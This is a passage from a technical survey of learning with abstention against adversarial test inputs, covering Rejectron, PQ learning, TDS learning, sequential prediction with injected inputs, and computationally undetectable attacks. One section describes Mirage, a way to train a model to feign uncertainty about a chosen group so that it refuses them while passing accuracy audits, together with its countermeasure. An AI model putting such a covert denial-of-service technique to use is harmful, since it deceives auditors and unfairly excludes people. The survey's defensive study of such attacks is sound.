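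URejectron can refuse inputs even when the training data determines their labels. Suppose again that 40, 50 and 60 are positive examples of an interval, and that the test batch has a cluster around 45. Every interval that contains 40 and 50 also contains 45, so the label must be positive, and Rejectron predicts it. URejectron ignores the training labels, so it can compare a rule that labels only a short stretch around 45 positive with one that labels everything negative. These two rules agree on all nine training inputs but disagree on the cluster, so URejectron refuses it. URejectron also needs a stronger oracle, which searches for the pair of rules whose disagreements best fit the data.

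### An unbounded attacker who sees the model

In PQ learning the attacker chooses Q with knowledge of P, f and the learning algorithm, but without seeing the trained model. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a stronger attacker, who sees the model and has unlimited computing power. The moves come in this order:

1. The defender draws n labelled training examples from P and trains h.
2. Chance supplies n natural test inputs, also from P.
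3. The attacker sees the training examples, the natural test inputs, f, h and the defender's code. It replaces as many of the test inputs as it likes with anything it likes.
4. The defender sees the resulting batch, without labels and without knowing which inputs the attacker has replaced, and chooses S.

The repetition attack fails because the defender moves last. Rejectron uses no randomness, so the attacker can work out in advance which S any batch will produce. This doesn't help the attacker, because the bound on errors holds for every batch.

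A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues objected that an attacker who knows h would presumably know S too, and would choose inputs from inside it. This is a serious problem for a defender who computes S once and keeps using it. The PQ guarantee covers later inputs only if they come from the same Q as the batch. If the attacker changes its strategy after seeing S, the defender has to collect a new batch and compute S again.

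The analysis also gives a guarantee for ordinary users whose inputs share a batch with the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues define a false rejection as the refusal of a natural test input that the attacker left unchanged. The unchanged inputs are some of the original n natural inputs, so false rejections can't outnumber the refusals that the same S would cause among all n. The bound on refusals of natural inputs therefore also bounds false rejections, as a share of the whole batch.

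Suppose this bound is 1% and the batch holds 100,000 inputs. If the attacker replaces 30,000 of them, at most 1,000 of the other 70,000, or about 1.4%, are falsely rejected. But if the attacker replaces 99,000, only 1,000 natural inputs remain, and the bound still allows 1,000 false rejections. The attacker might therefore get every remaining natural input rejected without violating the guarantee. The attacker also sees the natural inputs before choosing which to replace, so it can keep the ones that S is most likely to exclude.

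### What an attacker costs

When test inputs come from P, a learner that fits its training data has an error rate of order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, and doesn't need to refuse any inputs. When they come from an arbitrary distribution Q, Rejectron keeps both its error rate on Q and its refusal rate on P to order √(d/n).

The interval example shows where the square root comes from. With n training examples there are about n gaps, each holding roughly 1/n of the natural inputs. If the defender refuses only gaps that hold more than a share ε of the batch, it refuses fewer than 1/ε gaps, and so about 1/(εn) of natural inputs, or somewhat more if the attacker fills the widest gaps. For a general class the refusal rate is about d/(εn), again ignoring logarithms. Halving the error rate ε doubles the refusal rate, and the two rates are equal at √(d/n).

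Take d = 10 and n = 100,000. Without an attacker, the error rate is about 10/100,000, or 0.01%. With one, errors and refusals are each about √0.0001, or 1%, which is a hundred times as high. The defender would need a billion training examples to get back to 0.01%. With 100,000 examples, it can choose among combinations such as these:

| Wrong and accepted answers on Q | Natural inputs refused |
|---|---|
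| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.2% |

These figures leave out logarithms and constants, which matter at this scale. For the attacker who sees h, the full theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, errors on the batch and refusals of natural inputs are each at most

√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01 this comes to about 6%. For PQ learning, where the guarantee covers future inputs as well as the batch, Goldwasser and colleagues define

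ε* = √(8d · ln(2n)/n) + 8 · ln(16/δ)/n

and prove that refusals on P are at most ε* and errors on Q at most 2ε*. In the example, that allows 10% refusals and 20% errors.

No learner can improve on the rate √(d/n) for every class. To prove this, Goldwasser and colleagues use rules that label exactly d whole numbers positive. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, P is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 800,000, and Q is uniform over the first 2,828 of them, which include all ten positive ones. The training data covers only about an eighth of these 2,828 numbers, so roughly 2,475 are missing from it, along with about nine of the ten positive ones. The learner has no way to tell the missing numbers apart:

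- If it refuses them all, it refuses 2,475 of the 800,000 natural inputs, or about 0.3%.
- If it labels them all negative, it's wrong about nine of the 2,828 numbers in Q, which is also about 0.3%.
- If it labels them all positive, it's wrong about most of Q.

More unlabelled test inputs wouldn't help, because the learner could know Q exactly and face the same choice.

Too small a batch is also a problem. When the attacker chooses the batch directly, errors and refusals have a proven lower bound of order √(d/m), where d is the dimension of the class and m is the batch size, however many training examples there are. With d = 10 and m = 1,000, √(d/m) is 10%, which the bound multiplies by a small constant. To bring errors and refusals down to ε for every class of dimension d, a defender needs on the order of d/ε² training examples and on the order of d/ε² test inputs.

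### Noisy labels

The results so far assume that some rule in C labels every input correctly. Suppose instead that the best rule in C disagrees with the given labels on a share η of inputs, in both training and testing. Without an attacker, a learner with enough data can bring its error rate close to η. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that against arbitrary test distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error and refusal rates add up to less than √(η/8), however much data it has. If η is 1%, this lower bound is 3.5%.

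For η = 1%, the proof uses 14 rare inputs with misleading labels, each making up 0.5% of natural inputs. The training data labels all 14 negative, but the rule f labels one positive, so f disagrees with the training labels on 0.5% of natural inputs. The test inputs come only from these 14, and their labels follow f. A learner that refuses all 14 refuses 7% of natural inputs, and one that labels them all negative is wrong on a fourteenth of the test inputs, which is also about 7%. More training data doesn't help, because it repeats the same misleading labels.

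Rejectron comes within a constant factor of this floor if the defender knows η and reduces the penalty for disagreeing with h on training examples, but the constants are large. For η = 1% and unlimited data, the theorem allows errors of up to 30% and refusals of up to 57%. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that PQ learning may be especially difficult on tasks where machine learning can't reach a low error rate.

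The floor comes from wrong labels that are consistent. If each label is instead wrong at random, with a probability below one half, a defender can remove the noise with extra data. The defender trains a model on a separate set of noisy examples, then uses it to correct the labels of the n examples that Rejectron will use. The guarantees then return to order √(d/n). All n corrected labels have to be right, so this method needs at least on the order of dn² extra examples, which is at least 10^11 when d = 10 and n = 100,000.

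### Testing the assumptions

The guarantee requires that the true labelling stay the same between training and testing. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this holds for illegal images as long as the law defines them by their content alone, but fails if the law changes. Without labels from the test distribution, a learner can't detect such a change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes more generally that learning from adversarial test inputs is possible only if the training labels have some relationship to the test labels. The bounds don't change if the attacker adds training examples, as long as these carry their true labels and the n natural examples remain in the data.

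The class C must also contain f and still have a small VC dimension d. If it does not contain f, the noisy case and its floor apply. A richer class needs more data. With d = 1,000,000, keeping errors and refusals to about 1% would take some 10 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs, even ignoring the logarithms. When d is as large as n, √(d/n) is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Rejectron needs a batch of inputs, so a service that must answer each query at once can't run it before answering. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such a service could still use it in retrospect. An image filter could answer immediately, run Rejectron once a day, and send the refused images to a person for inspection. This doesn't undo any harm done before the check. The NeurIPS reviewer doubted that developers would often have unlabelled inputs from Q without being able to label them. The paper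 does give an example of this, in which a messaging platform may have only public messages to train on, while privacy rules forbid anyone from labelling the private messages it must also classify.

Later work relaxes the need for a batch of test inputs. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies inputs that arrive one at a time, some natural and some from an attacker. The learner answers or refuses each input and then finds out its true label. Against an attacker who fixes its inputs in advance, the learner makes on the order of √(dT) mistakes over T rounds and refuses about as many natural inputs. With d = 10 and T = 100,000, that is about 1,000 of each, or 1%, which matches Rejectron's rate. But the learner needs correct labels, at least for the inputs it answers, whereas Rejectron needs none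 from the test batch. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to systems that learn a sequence of actions by imitation and can stop partway.

Refusals on Q can also be a serious problem, even though the definition doesn't count them. Another reviewer pointed out that a model may refuse a large share of Q. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning where it would refuse some groups of people more often than others. Commercial systems that classified gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training data contained mostly light-skinned ones. A PQ learner might refuse those faces instead of misclassifying them, which could also be harmful. In such cases, they say, developers should collect more diverse training data or not build the system.

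A defender with a batch of test inputs may not need to refuse any of them if the attacker can make only limited changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), a thesis by Montasser, one of the four authors, shows this for an attacker who can move each input by at most R. If some rule in C gives the correct label everywhere within 2R of natural inputs, a learner that sees the whole altered batch can label nearly all of it correctly without refusing any. Tramèr's theorem has the same factor of two.

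The last assumption is that the oracle is available. Although f fits the training data perfectly, Rejectron's artificial dataset also contains test inputs with deliberately reversed labels, so usually no rule fits all of it. Kalai and Kanade note that the oracle must therefore handle arbitrary label noise, which can be much harder than fitting a rule to clean data. They showed that a weaker oracle is enough.

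The oracle matters for attacks that efficient tests can't detect. Suppose that h would err on 30% of an attacker's batch, and that Rejectron accepts wrong answers on at most 1% of that batch and refuses at most 1% of natural inputs. It must then refuse at least 29% of the attacker's batch. The gap between the two refusal rates is at least 0.28, which is an advantage of at least 0.14, so anyone who can run Rejectron can detect the attack. An attack can cause this many errors and remain undetected only if the defender can't meet Rejectron's requirements. The defender may have too little data, no suitable class C, or too little computing power to carry out the oracle's search.

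## 2020 to 2026: How much a learner must refuse

Rejectron handles arbitrary test inputs, but it needs a batch of them and an oracle that may be too slow to run. Its errors and refusals shrink no faster than √(d/n). Researchers have looked for guarantees that avoid some of these limitations by restricting the attacker or the natural distribution, or by counting refusals differently.

### Refusing inputs far from the training data

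*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker that a defender can resist without seeing a batch. The attacker changes an input's features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from the input just before it chooses a label. An imperceptible change to an image can move its features a long way, so the attacker may move a natural input's features any distance, but only along a line in a random direction (or, more generally, within a random subspace). The true label stays the same. The attacker knows the training data, the classifier and the direction before choosing how far to move.

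Against this attacker, any classifier that always answers fails on at least one class. For almost every input in that class, moving in a random direction lets the attacker get a wrong answer with probability nearly one half or more. This is because a ball in feature space can be made so large that almost all natural inputs lie close to its centre, relative to its size. The classifier labels every point in the ball, so at least one label, say "explicit", covers no more than half of it. Moving a random distance in a random direction from an explicit image near the centre therefore leads to a differently labelled point about half the time or more. The attacker can work out the distance, so only the direction needs to be random. The argument holds however far apart the classes are and whatever the shape of the boundary between them.

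The defence of Balcan and colleagues gives an input the label of the nearest training example, but refuses if that example is more than a distance τ away. The attacker now has to bring the features within τ of a training example with a different label. Suppose there is one such example, at a distance of 10τ. In a plane, a random line through the input passes close enough to it 6.4% of the time. In three dimensions this falls to 0.5%, and in four to 0.04%. With k features and n training examples, the attacker's chance is at most about

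n · (Aτ/r)^(k−1),

where r is the distance to the nearest training example with a different label and A is a constant. The networks in their experiments compute 512 features, so the chance is negligible if τ is well below r.

A small τ also makes the defender refuse natural inputs that lie far from every training example. Balcan and colleagues prove that these refusals stay below a share δ if natural inputs form tight clusters. Balls of radius τ/2 must cover all but a share δ of each class, and each ball must hold enough of P to be almost certain to contain a training example. Any other input in the ball is then within τ of that example, so the defender answers it. The share of P each ball must hold is of order k · ln(n)/n. For 512 features and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is about 11% of all natural inputs, more than the 10% in each of the ten classes. Unless its constant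 is small, the theorem doesn't explain the low refusal rates they measured.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for attacks along a random line. In the last two rows, the defender first deleted every training example within τ of another with a different label.

| Classifier | Natural inputs wrong | Attacked inputs wrong | Natural inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, always answers | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
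| Nearest neighbour, τ = 3 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Nearest neighbour, τ = 2 | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 3, with deletion | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| τ = 2, with deletion | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

Refusing inputs near the linear classifier's boundary would not have helped, because the attacker can move far past the boundary to where the classifier is confident. The features used for this table came from a network trained with labels. With features learned without labels, reducing the error under attack to 1.2% required refusing a third of natural images.

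The guarantee depends on the attack direction being random. Real attackers search for a direction that works, and each additional dimension they control lowers the exponent in the bound by one.

### A fixed price for each refusal

Balcan and colleagues chose τ by minimising the error under attack plus a constant times the share of natural inputs refused. The constant acts as a price for refusing. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, used such a price for arbitrary test inputs ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). Let c be the cost of a refusal as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer. The loss on a test batch is

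c · (share refused) + (share answered wrongly).

Both shares are measured on the test batch, whereas PQ learning counts refusals on examples drawn from P. With two possible labels, c should be below one half, since otherwise the defender would do at least as well on average by tossing a coin as by refusing.

Their algorithm trains h on the labelled examples and then considers every rule in C that fits those examples. For any choice of refusals, it can work out the highest loss that h would suffer if one of these rules were the true one. It picks the refusals that make this highest loss as small as possible. The calculation involves no unknown quantities. A defender who somehow knew which inputs an attacker had replaced could refuse exactly those, but the algorithm has already considered that choice, so its own worst case is no higher. This gives an expected loss of at most

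c · (total variation distance between P and Q) + (2d/n) · log₂(3n).

Suppose a wrong answer costs a company $100 and a refusal costs $20 because a person must check the input, so c = 0.2. One tenth of the test inputs are of a kind missing from the training data, and the rest follow the training distribution, so the distance between P and Q is 0.1. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.020 + 0.0036 = 0.0236, or $2.36 per input. Refusing everything would cost $20 per input. Answering everything could cost an average of $10 per input from errors on the unfamiliar tenth alone.

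The PQ guarantee is much weaker here. For the same d and n, it allows refusals on 10% of P and errors on 20% of Q. Refusals on Q could then reach 20%, and the loss could reach 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.24, or $24, which is more than the cost of refusing everything. The constants in the proofs explain some of this difference, but the rates differ too. Without constants and logarithms, the fixed-price bound adds d/n, or 0.01%, to the cost of the unfamiliar inputs, while the PQ bound adds √(d/n), or 1%.

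The lower bound for PQ learning doesn't apply here because refusals on P no longer count. In the example used to prove that bound, the learner had to refuse 0.3% of natural inputs or make errors on 0.3% of Q. When each refusal adds a fixed loss c, the learner can accept the errors instead, for a loss of 0.003. P and Q barely overlap in that example, so the upper bound on the loss is almost c.

The total variation distance can overstate how much a defender must refuse, as it did for the mushroom classifier. Kalai and Kanade therefore prove a second version of the bound. The defender picks a number k ≥ 1, and the bound counts refusals only where Q is more than k times as likely as P, but its other term is multiplied by k. The nine familiar mushroom species are ten times as common in the test data as in training. With k = 10, the bound counts only the new species, and for the same c, d and n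 it falls from 0.186 to 0.056.

A learner with the guarantee for a fixed loss per refusal can also do PQ learning at the usual rate of √(d/n), on average. It runs the algorithm on a mixture that is mostly P with a share √(d/n) of Q, and counts each refusal as a loss of about √(d/n). In the example, Q makes up 1% of the mixture and each refusal counts as a loss of about 0.01. The algorithm refuses readily because each refusal adds little loss, but refusing natural inputs still increases the total loss because the mixture is mostly P. Converting a PQ guarantee into a fixed-loss guarantee is less accurate, because it adds √(d/n) to the loss where the direct method adds d/n.

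The bound for a fixed penalty for refusing limits only the total of wrong answers and refusal penalties. If an attacker replaces 30% of a batch and each refusal carries a penalty of 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 plus a term that vanishes as n grows. A defender with unlimited data could meet it by answering 6% of the batch wrongly and refusing nothing. Rejectron has a separate limit on wrong answers, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

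When the test inputs come from a distribution Q, the bound also holds only on average over batches. If each input drawn from Q has a 50% chance of being of a kind missing from training, a batch of 10,000 will usually contain about 5,000 unfamiliar inputs, but roughly one batch in 40 will contain 5,100 or more. The defender must then reject the extra inputs or risk misclassifying them, however good its algorithm is.

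### The computing cost

The classification algorithm with a fixed penalty for each abstention needs the same oracle as Rejectron, one that can learn from noisy labels, a task called agnostic learning. In their other paper of 2021, Kalai and Kanade gave evidence that PQ learning is easier than agnostic learning but harder than ordinary learning, where some rule in C fits every label. They proved PQ learning equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to "reliable" learning, in which labels may be arbitrary and the learner must produce almost no false positives while identifying about as many positives as the best rule in C that produces none.

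Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains h and then handles the inputs that h labels positive and negative separately. Among the inputs that h labels negative, almost all the natural ones really are negative, while any test input that h gets wrong is really positive. The true rule f therefore picks out the wrongly labelled test inputs and almost no natural ones. The defender doesn't know f, but because f is in C, a reliable learner can find a rule that picks out about as many test inputs. The defender refuses those inputs and repeats the search.

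Two classes of rules suggest that all three tasks differ in difficulty. One is the class of parity rules. A parity rule looks at certain positions in a string of bits and labels the string positive if those positions contain an odd number of ones. PQ learning is easy for this class because the defender can work out the label of any bitwise sum of training strings from their labels, and can refuse all other strings. But no efficient method was known for learning parities from noisy labels, and the security of several cryptographic systems depends on there being none.

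A conjunction labels an input positive if it meets every condition on a list. Ordinary learners handle conjunctions easily, but an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would also give an efficient learner for DNF formulas, which label an input positive if it meets every condition on at least one of several lists. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) still describes learning DNF formulas as a long-standing open problem.

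These obstacles arise when P can be any distribution. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* contains the first efficient PQ learners for specific natural choices of P, with Q still arbitrary. If P is a Gaussian over D features and f is a halfspace, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, the running time is D^O(log 1/ε). Earlier algorithms needed time exponential in a power of D even here. If P is uniform over strings of D bits and f is a decision tree of size s, the running time is D^O(log(s/ε)).

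The algorithm uses polynomials in the features to compare test inputs with natural ones. If the square of some low-degree polynomial is much larger on average over the test inputs than over P, there is a threshold above which nearly all test inputs are outliers relative to P. The defender refuses every input above that threshold and repeats the process until no such polynomial remains. The share of natural inputs refused is at most ε/2 plus a chosen fraction of the total variation distance between P and Q, so this limit falls as Q approaches P.

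This filtering works for classes in which every rule f lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together on natural inputs. The gap between the two polynomials is a low-degree polynomial, so filtering keeps it small on the accepted test inputs. A model fitted to the natural labels then remains accurate on those inputs.

The 2024 proof requires the average squared gap to be small. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) requires only the gap itself to be small, which polynomials of much lower degree can achieve for some classes. Its filter, like Slice-and-Dice, examines inputs that the trained model labels positive separately from those it labels negative. The table gives running times for constant error and refusal rates. A polynomial threshold rule labels an input positive where some polynomial is above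 zero. Log-concave distributions include the Gaussian.

| Class of rules | Natural distribution P | Earlier best | Iterative Chow Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial thresholds of degree 2 | Uniform bits | 2^O(D) | polynomial in D |
| Functions of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave | none known | polynomial in D |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform bits | about D^√s | D^O(log² s) |

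These improvements may appear only for very large problems. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, log₂² s is less than √s only when s exceeds 65,536, and by then both exponents are above 250.

When a single rule determines every label in training and testing, Chandrasekaran and colleagues guarantee a refusal rate of at most η on P and an error rate of at most ε on Q. With noisy labels, the error bound gains a term that grows as η shrinks. If the best rule disagrees with 1% of the training labels and 1% of the test labels, and no rule fits the training data better, the error bound is 1% + (1% + 1%)/η + ε. This is 21% plus ε for η = 10%, and 11% plus ε for η = 20%.

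Klivans and colleagues avoid assumptions about P in another way, by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test data. This makes PQ learning of halfspaces efficient for any P and Q. The learner uses these labels to estimate the boundary closely, classifies inputs far enough from it that the small error in the estimate can't make the answer wrong, and refuses the rest. If many natural inputs lie near the boundary, the learner first transforms the data to spread the inputs out.

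### Refusing a whole test distribution

A learner can also refuse the entire test distribution Q instead of single inputs. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan introduced this option in 2024 as testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. The learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution P and unlabelled examples from Q, and either rejects Q or returns a classifier with error at most ε on Q. It must accept when Q equals P.

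This definition lets the learner reject Q whenever it differs from P at all. If an attacker controls one input in a thousand, the learner may refuse the other 999 as well, and some early algorithms did reject distributions that differed from P by much less than ε. The 2024 algorithms that filter with polynomials also gave the first "tolerant" TDS learners, which must accept when the total variation distance between P and Q is below a certain multiple of ε.

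Klivans and colleagues proved that when P can be any distribution, accepting or rejecting Q as a whole doesn't take much less computation than judging each input. Their proof turns any TDS learner into a PQ learner. If the TDS learner accepts Q, the PQ learner uses its classifier and refuses nothing. If it rejects Q, it has distinguished between a sample of, say, 1,000 inputs from P and a sample of the same size from Q. As the inputs from P are replaced one at a time with inputs from Q, the probability of rejection rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so at least one of the 1,000 replacements must raise it by about 0.001. The learner therefore contains a test for single inputs whose alarm rates on P and Q differ by about 0.001.

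The PQ learner uses such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions, and runs the TDS learner again within each region. It stops dividing a region when the TDS learner accepts it, or when nearly all the region's inputs come from one of the two distributions. It refuses inputs in regions that are almost entirely from Q. In regions that are almost entirely from P, it can give any answer, because too few inputs from Q fall there to matter.

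The known obstacles to PQ learning therefore apply to TDS learning too, even for halfspaces. Rejecting the whole distribution may still save time when P has a known form. For halfspaces with noisy labels and Gaussian P, the 2024 algorithms take about D^(1/ε⁴) time for PQ learning and D^(1/ε²) for tolerant TDS learning.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the setting that Blanchard and colleagues later used. Natural inputs and inputs injected by an attacker arrive one at a time over T rounds. The learner doesn't know which are which, but the labels it sees afterwards are correct even for injected inputs. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but a refusal counts only if the input was natural. If refusing injected inputs also counted, the attacker could worsen the learner's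 score simply by injecting more of them.

Suppose the true rule labels every number above some threshold positive, and natural inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Once the learner knows that 20 is negative and 60 is positive, only the labels of numbers between them are in doubt. If the learner had to label every input, an attacker could cause an unlimited number of mistakes by repeatedly choosing numbers from the remaining gap.

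A learner that knows P can instead predict whichever label would, if correct, leave the larger gap. On the input 50 it predicts "positive", which would leave the gap from 20 to 50. If that is wrong, only the gap from 50 to 60 remains. Each mistake at least halves the gap, so after 17 mistakes the gap contains fewer than one in 100,000 natural inputs. From then on the learner refuses every input in the gap, and over 100,000 rounds it refuses fewer than one natural input on average.

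Goel and colleagues extended this idea to every class of finite VC dimension. They measure the remaining doubt by the probability that the rules not yet ruled out can label a few fresh natural inputs in every possible way. When the learner knows P, its mistakes and natural refusals add up to order d² log T. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to order d log T in November 2026. For any chosen β > 0, their learner makes at most

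d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3)

mistakes and refuses at most 2T/β natural inputs on average. With d = 10 and T = 100,000, setting β = 100,000 gives at most 400 mistakes and 2 refusals. Setting β = 1,000 gives at most 240 mistakes and 200 refusals.

A learner that doesn't know P can't tell how many natural inputs the gap contains, because the inputs it has seen there may all have come from the attacker. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that not knowing P hurts the learner even when d = 1. Their example, for T = 10,000, divides the stream into 100 blocks of 100 rounds. Each block draws its inputs from its own set of 100 candidates, only one of which is positive, and earlier blocks give no information about which one. The inputs in one randomly chosen block come from P, and the attacker injects the inputs in the other 99.

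In each round until the positive candidate appears, the learner has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly refusing a natural input if it refuses, and about a 1 in 100 chance of a mistake if it answers "negative". Either way, the expected total of these errors over 10,000 rounds is of order √T, or about 100. A learner that knew P would recognise the natural block and could safely refuse every input from the other blocks.

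For unknown P, Goel and colleagues achieved a total close to √T for classes of VC dimension 1 and for rectangles. Edelman and Goel added halfspaces in the plane, with a total of about T^(2/3). *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with a total of about T^(3/4) against an attacker who fixes its inputs in advance. Over a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, √T is 1,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

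Blanchard and colleagues then settled the trade-off between mistakes and refusals for attackers who fix their inputs in advance. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep mistakes to order T^α and refusals of natural inputs to order dT^(1−α), and for some classes no learner can do better. The two bounds multiply to dT, so halving the bound on mistakes doubles the bound on refusals, as it does for Rejectron.

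An attacker who adapts to the learner's past answers is harder to handle because it can interfere with the learner's estimates. Yu and Blanchard asked whether any learner can cope with such an attacker for every class of finite VC dimension. The results so far require additional structure, such as that of linear classifiers. Less is known about noisy labels. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, Heinzler (2025) corrected inaccuracies in the arguments of Goel and colleagues and gave the first analysis with random labels, but only for threshold rules.

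### Stopping partway through a task

A learner can also refuse partway through a sequence of actions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers a learner that imitates an expert. It has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the situations in a test environment. For example, cars with sensors may record how their drivers steer in one city, while dashcam videos from another city show only the road. The learner must rarely stop in the training environment. In the test environment, its expected cost until it stops may exceed the expert's by at most ε.

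If Rejectron were applied separately at each step, the errors allowed at each step would add up, and the analysis would require H² times as many examples for a task of H steps, or a million times as many for 1,000 steps. The paper's algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead handles the whole sequence at once. It chooses one policy that fits all the recordings and a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit them. The learner follows the chosen policy until a validator would act differently, and then stops. The number of validators depends on the required accuracy but not on the length of the task. When policies are deterministic and total costs stay bounded, the number of recordings needed doesn't grow with the length of the task either, unless longer tasks require a richer class of policies.

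The guarantee does not account for anything that happens after the learner stops. This suits a car that can pull over before it reaches an icy road, but if stopping is dangerous, the guarantee leaves out the main risk.

### Refusal as a way to deny service

The bounds so far assume that the defender wants to answer natural inputs. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, consider an institution that wants to refuse some of them. A lender could avoid certain applicants by having its model report that it is "uncertain" about them, then sending them through a long review that leads many to give up. Regulators would see few outright rejections. A low refusal rate on P doesn't rule this out. If the group makes up 1% of applicants, refusing all of them adds only one percentage point to the overall rate.

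Rabanser and colleagues built such an attack, called Mirage. The attacker trains the model normally on most inputs, but on a chosen group trains it to spread its confidence almost evenly over the labels, with slightly more on the correct one. With two labels, the model might give 55% to the correct label and 45% to the other. A lender that refuses whenever confidence is below 80% would refuse the whole group. The model's most likely label is still correct, so an audit of its accuracy would not reveal the attack.

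Their countermeasure, Confidential Guardian, checks whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 55% confident about a set of inputs but is right 95% of the time, its confidence is 40 percentage points too low. An auditor supplies labelled reference data for the test, and the institution uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the mismatch stays below a public limit. The proof convinces the auditor that the hidden model produced these results, without revealing the model. Proving only that the institution ran its model correctly would not be enough, because the false uncertainty is part of the model.

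The reference data must include the people whom the institution is refusing. A 40-point mismatch between confidence and accuracy among them adds 0.4 points to the dataset's average mismatch if they make up 1% of the data, and 8 points if they make up 20%. The test also detects any other mismatch, so failing it doesn't prove that the institution acted deliberately.

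## 2024 and 2025: Attacks that no efficient test can recognise

Rejectron detects any attack that causes many errors, as long as the defender can perform the search it requires. Researchers had already found that limited computing power can prevent robustness even when data is plentiful. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, built a task on which an efficient learner can find an accurate classifier, but no efficient learner of a broad type can find a robust one, although a slow learner can. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, described tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently, and proved that such tasks can be used to build cryptographic tools. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage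 Computational Hardness*, used computational limits against the attacker. Small changes can fool their classifier, but no efficient attacker can find those changes without breaking standard cryptography.

These three papers limit how far the attacker may move an input, but Głuch and colleagues drop that limit. Their attacker may send any input, but succeeds only if efficient tests can't tell its inputs from natural ones.

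### Defence, transferable attack and watermark

Both parties are circuits of limited size. A natural distribution P and a true labelling f are chosen at random from a known range of possibilities, and both parties can draw labelled examples. Głuch and colleagues define three schemes that one of the parties might be able to carry out.

A defence is the batch test described earlier, for a model h with error at most ε. In the formal definition, the attacker has a full copy of h. A natural batch of q inputs must go unflagged with probability at least c. The probability that an attacker's batch both goes unflagged and makes h err on more than a fraction 7ε of its inputs must be at most s, where s < c.

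In a transferable attack, the attacker sends a batch of inputs without having seen the defender's model. Every defender within the size budget must get more than a 2ε fraction of the batch wrong, with at least a stated probability, and no test within the budget can distinguish the batch from a natural one by more than a stated gap. In experimental work, an attack "transfers" if inputs made to fool one model also fool another. This definition is much stricter, because the same attack must work against every defender within the size budget, including one that trains its model after seeing the batch.

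A watermark lets the owner of a model recognise copies of it. The owner publishes the model, h, and keeps a batch of test questions that look like natural inputs. Someone with the owner's budget who trains a model from scratch can answer the questions with at most a fraction 2ε wrong. Someone with a smaller budget who has copied h gets more than that fraction wrong, and can't tell that they are test questions. A high error rate on the batch is therefore evidence of copying. The owner corresponds to the attacker and the copier to the defender, because a copier who could answer or recognise the questions could use that ability to build a defence.

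The main theorem uses a large budget N and a small budget M, which is about √N/log N. If N is 10^12 gates, M is about 25,000. Suppose circuits of size M can learn the task to error ε with probability above 47/48, and a description of the model and the batch also fits within M. Then at least one of the three schemes exists:

| Scheme | Size of the party that carries it out | Size of the opponents | Probabilities in the formal theorem |
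|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | order N | below M | natural batch unflagged: at least 13/24; harmful batch unflagged: at most 11/24 |
| Watermark | N | below M | independent model answers well: at least 21/24; copier answers well: at most 19/24 |
| Transferable attack | N | up to N | defender errs on more than 2ε: at least 3/24 |

The schemes are not mutually exclusive. The proof treats each input length separately, so which scheme exists may change from one length to the next.

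### A game between circuits

Głuch and colleagues prove the theorem with a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Each side chooses a circuit of size at most M, and play goes as follows:

1. The attacker's circuit produces a model h and a batch of inputs.
2. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives that batch or a natural one.
3. The defender's circuit reads h and the batch, labels every input and decides whether to flag the batch.

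If the batch came from the attacker, the defender wins by flagging it or by mislabelling at most 2ε of it. If the batch was natural, the defender wins only by leaving it unflagged and mislabelling at most 2ε of it. The defender wins automatically if h has error above ε, so the attacker gains nothing from supplying a bad model.

There are finitely many circuits of size M, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. Each side has a best random mixture of circuits and loses nothing by announcing it in advance. Let v be the probability that the defender wins when both sides play their best mixtures.

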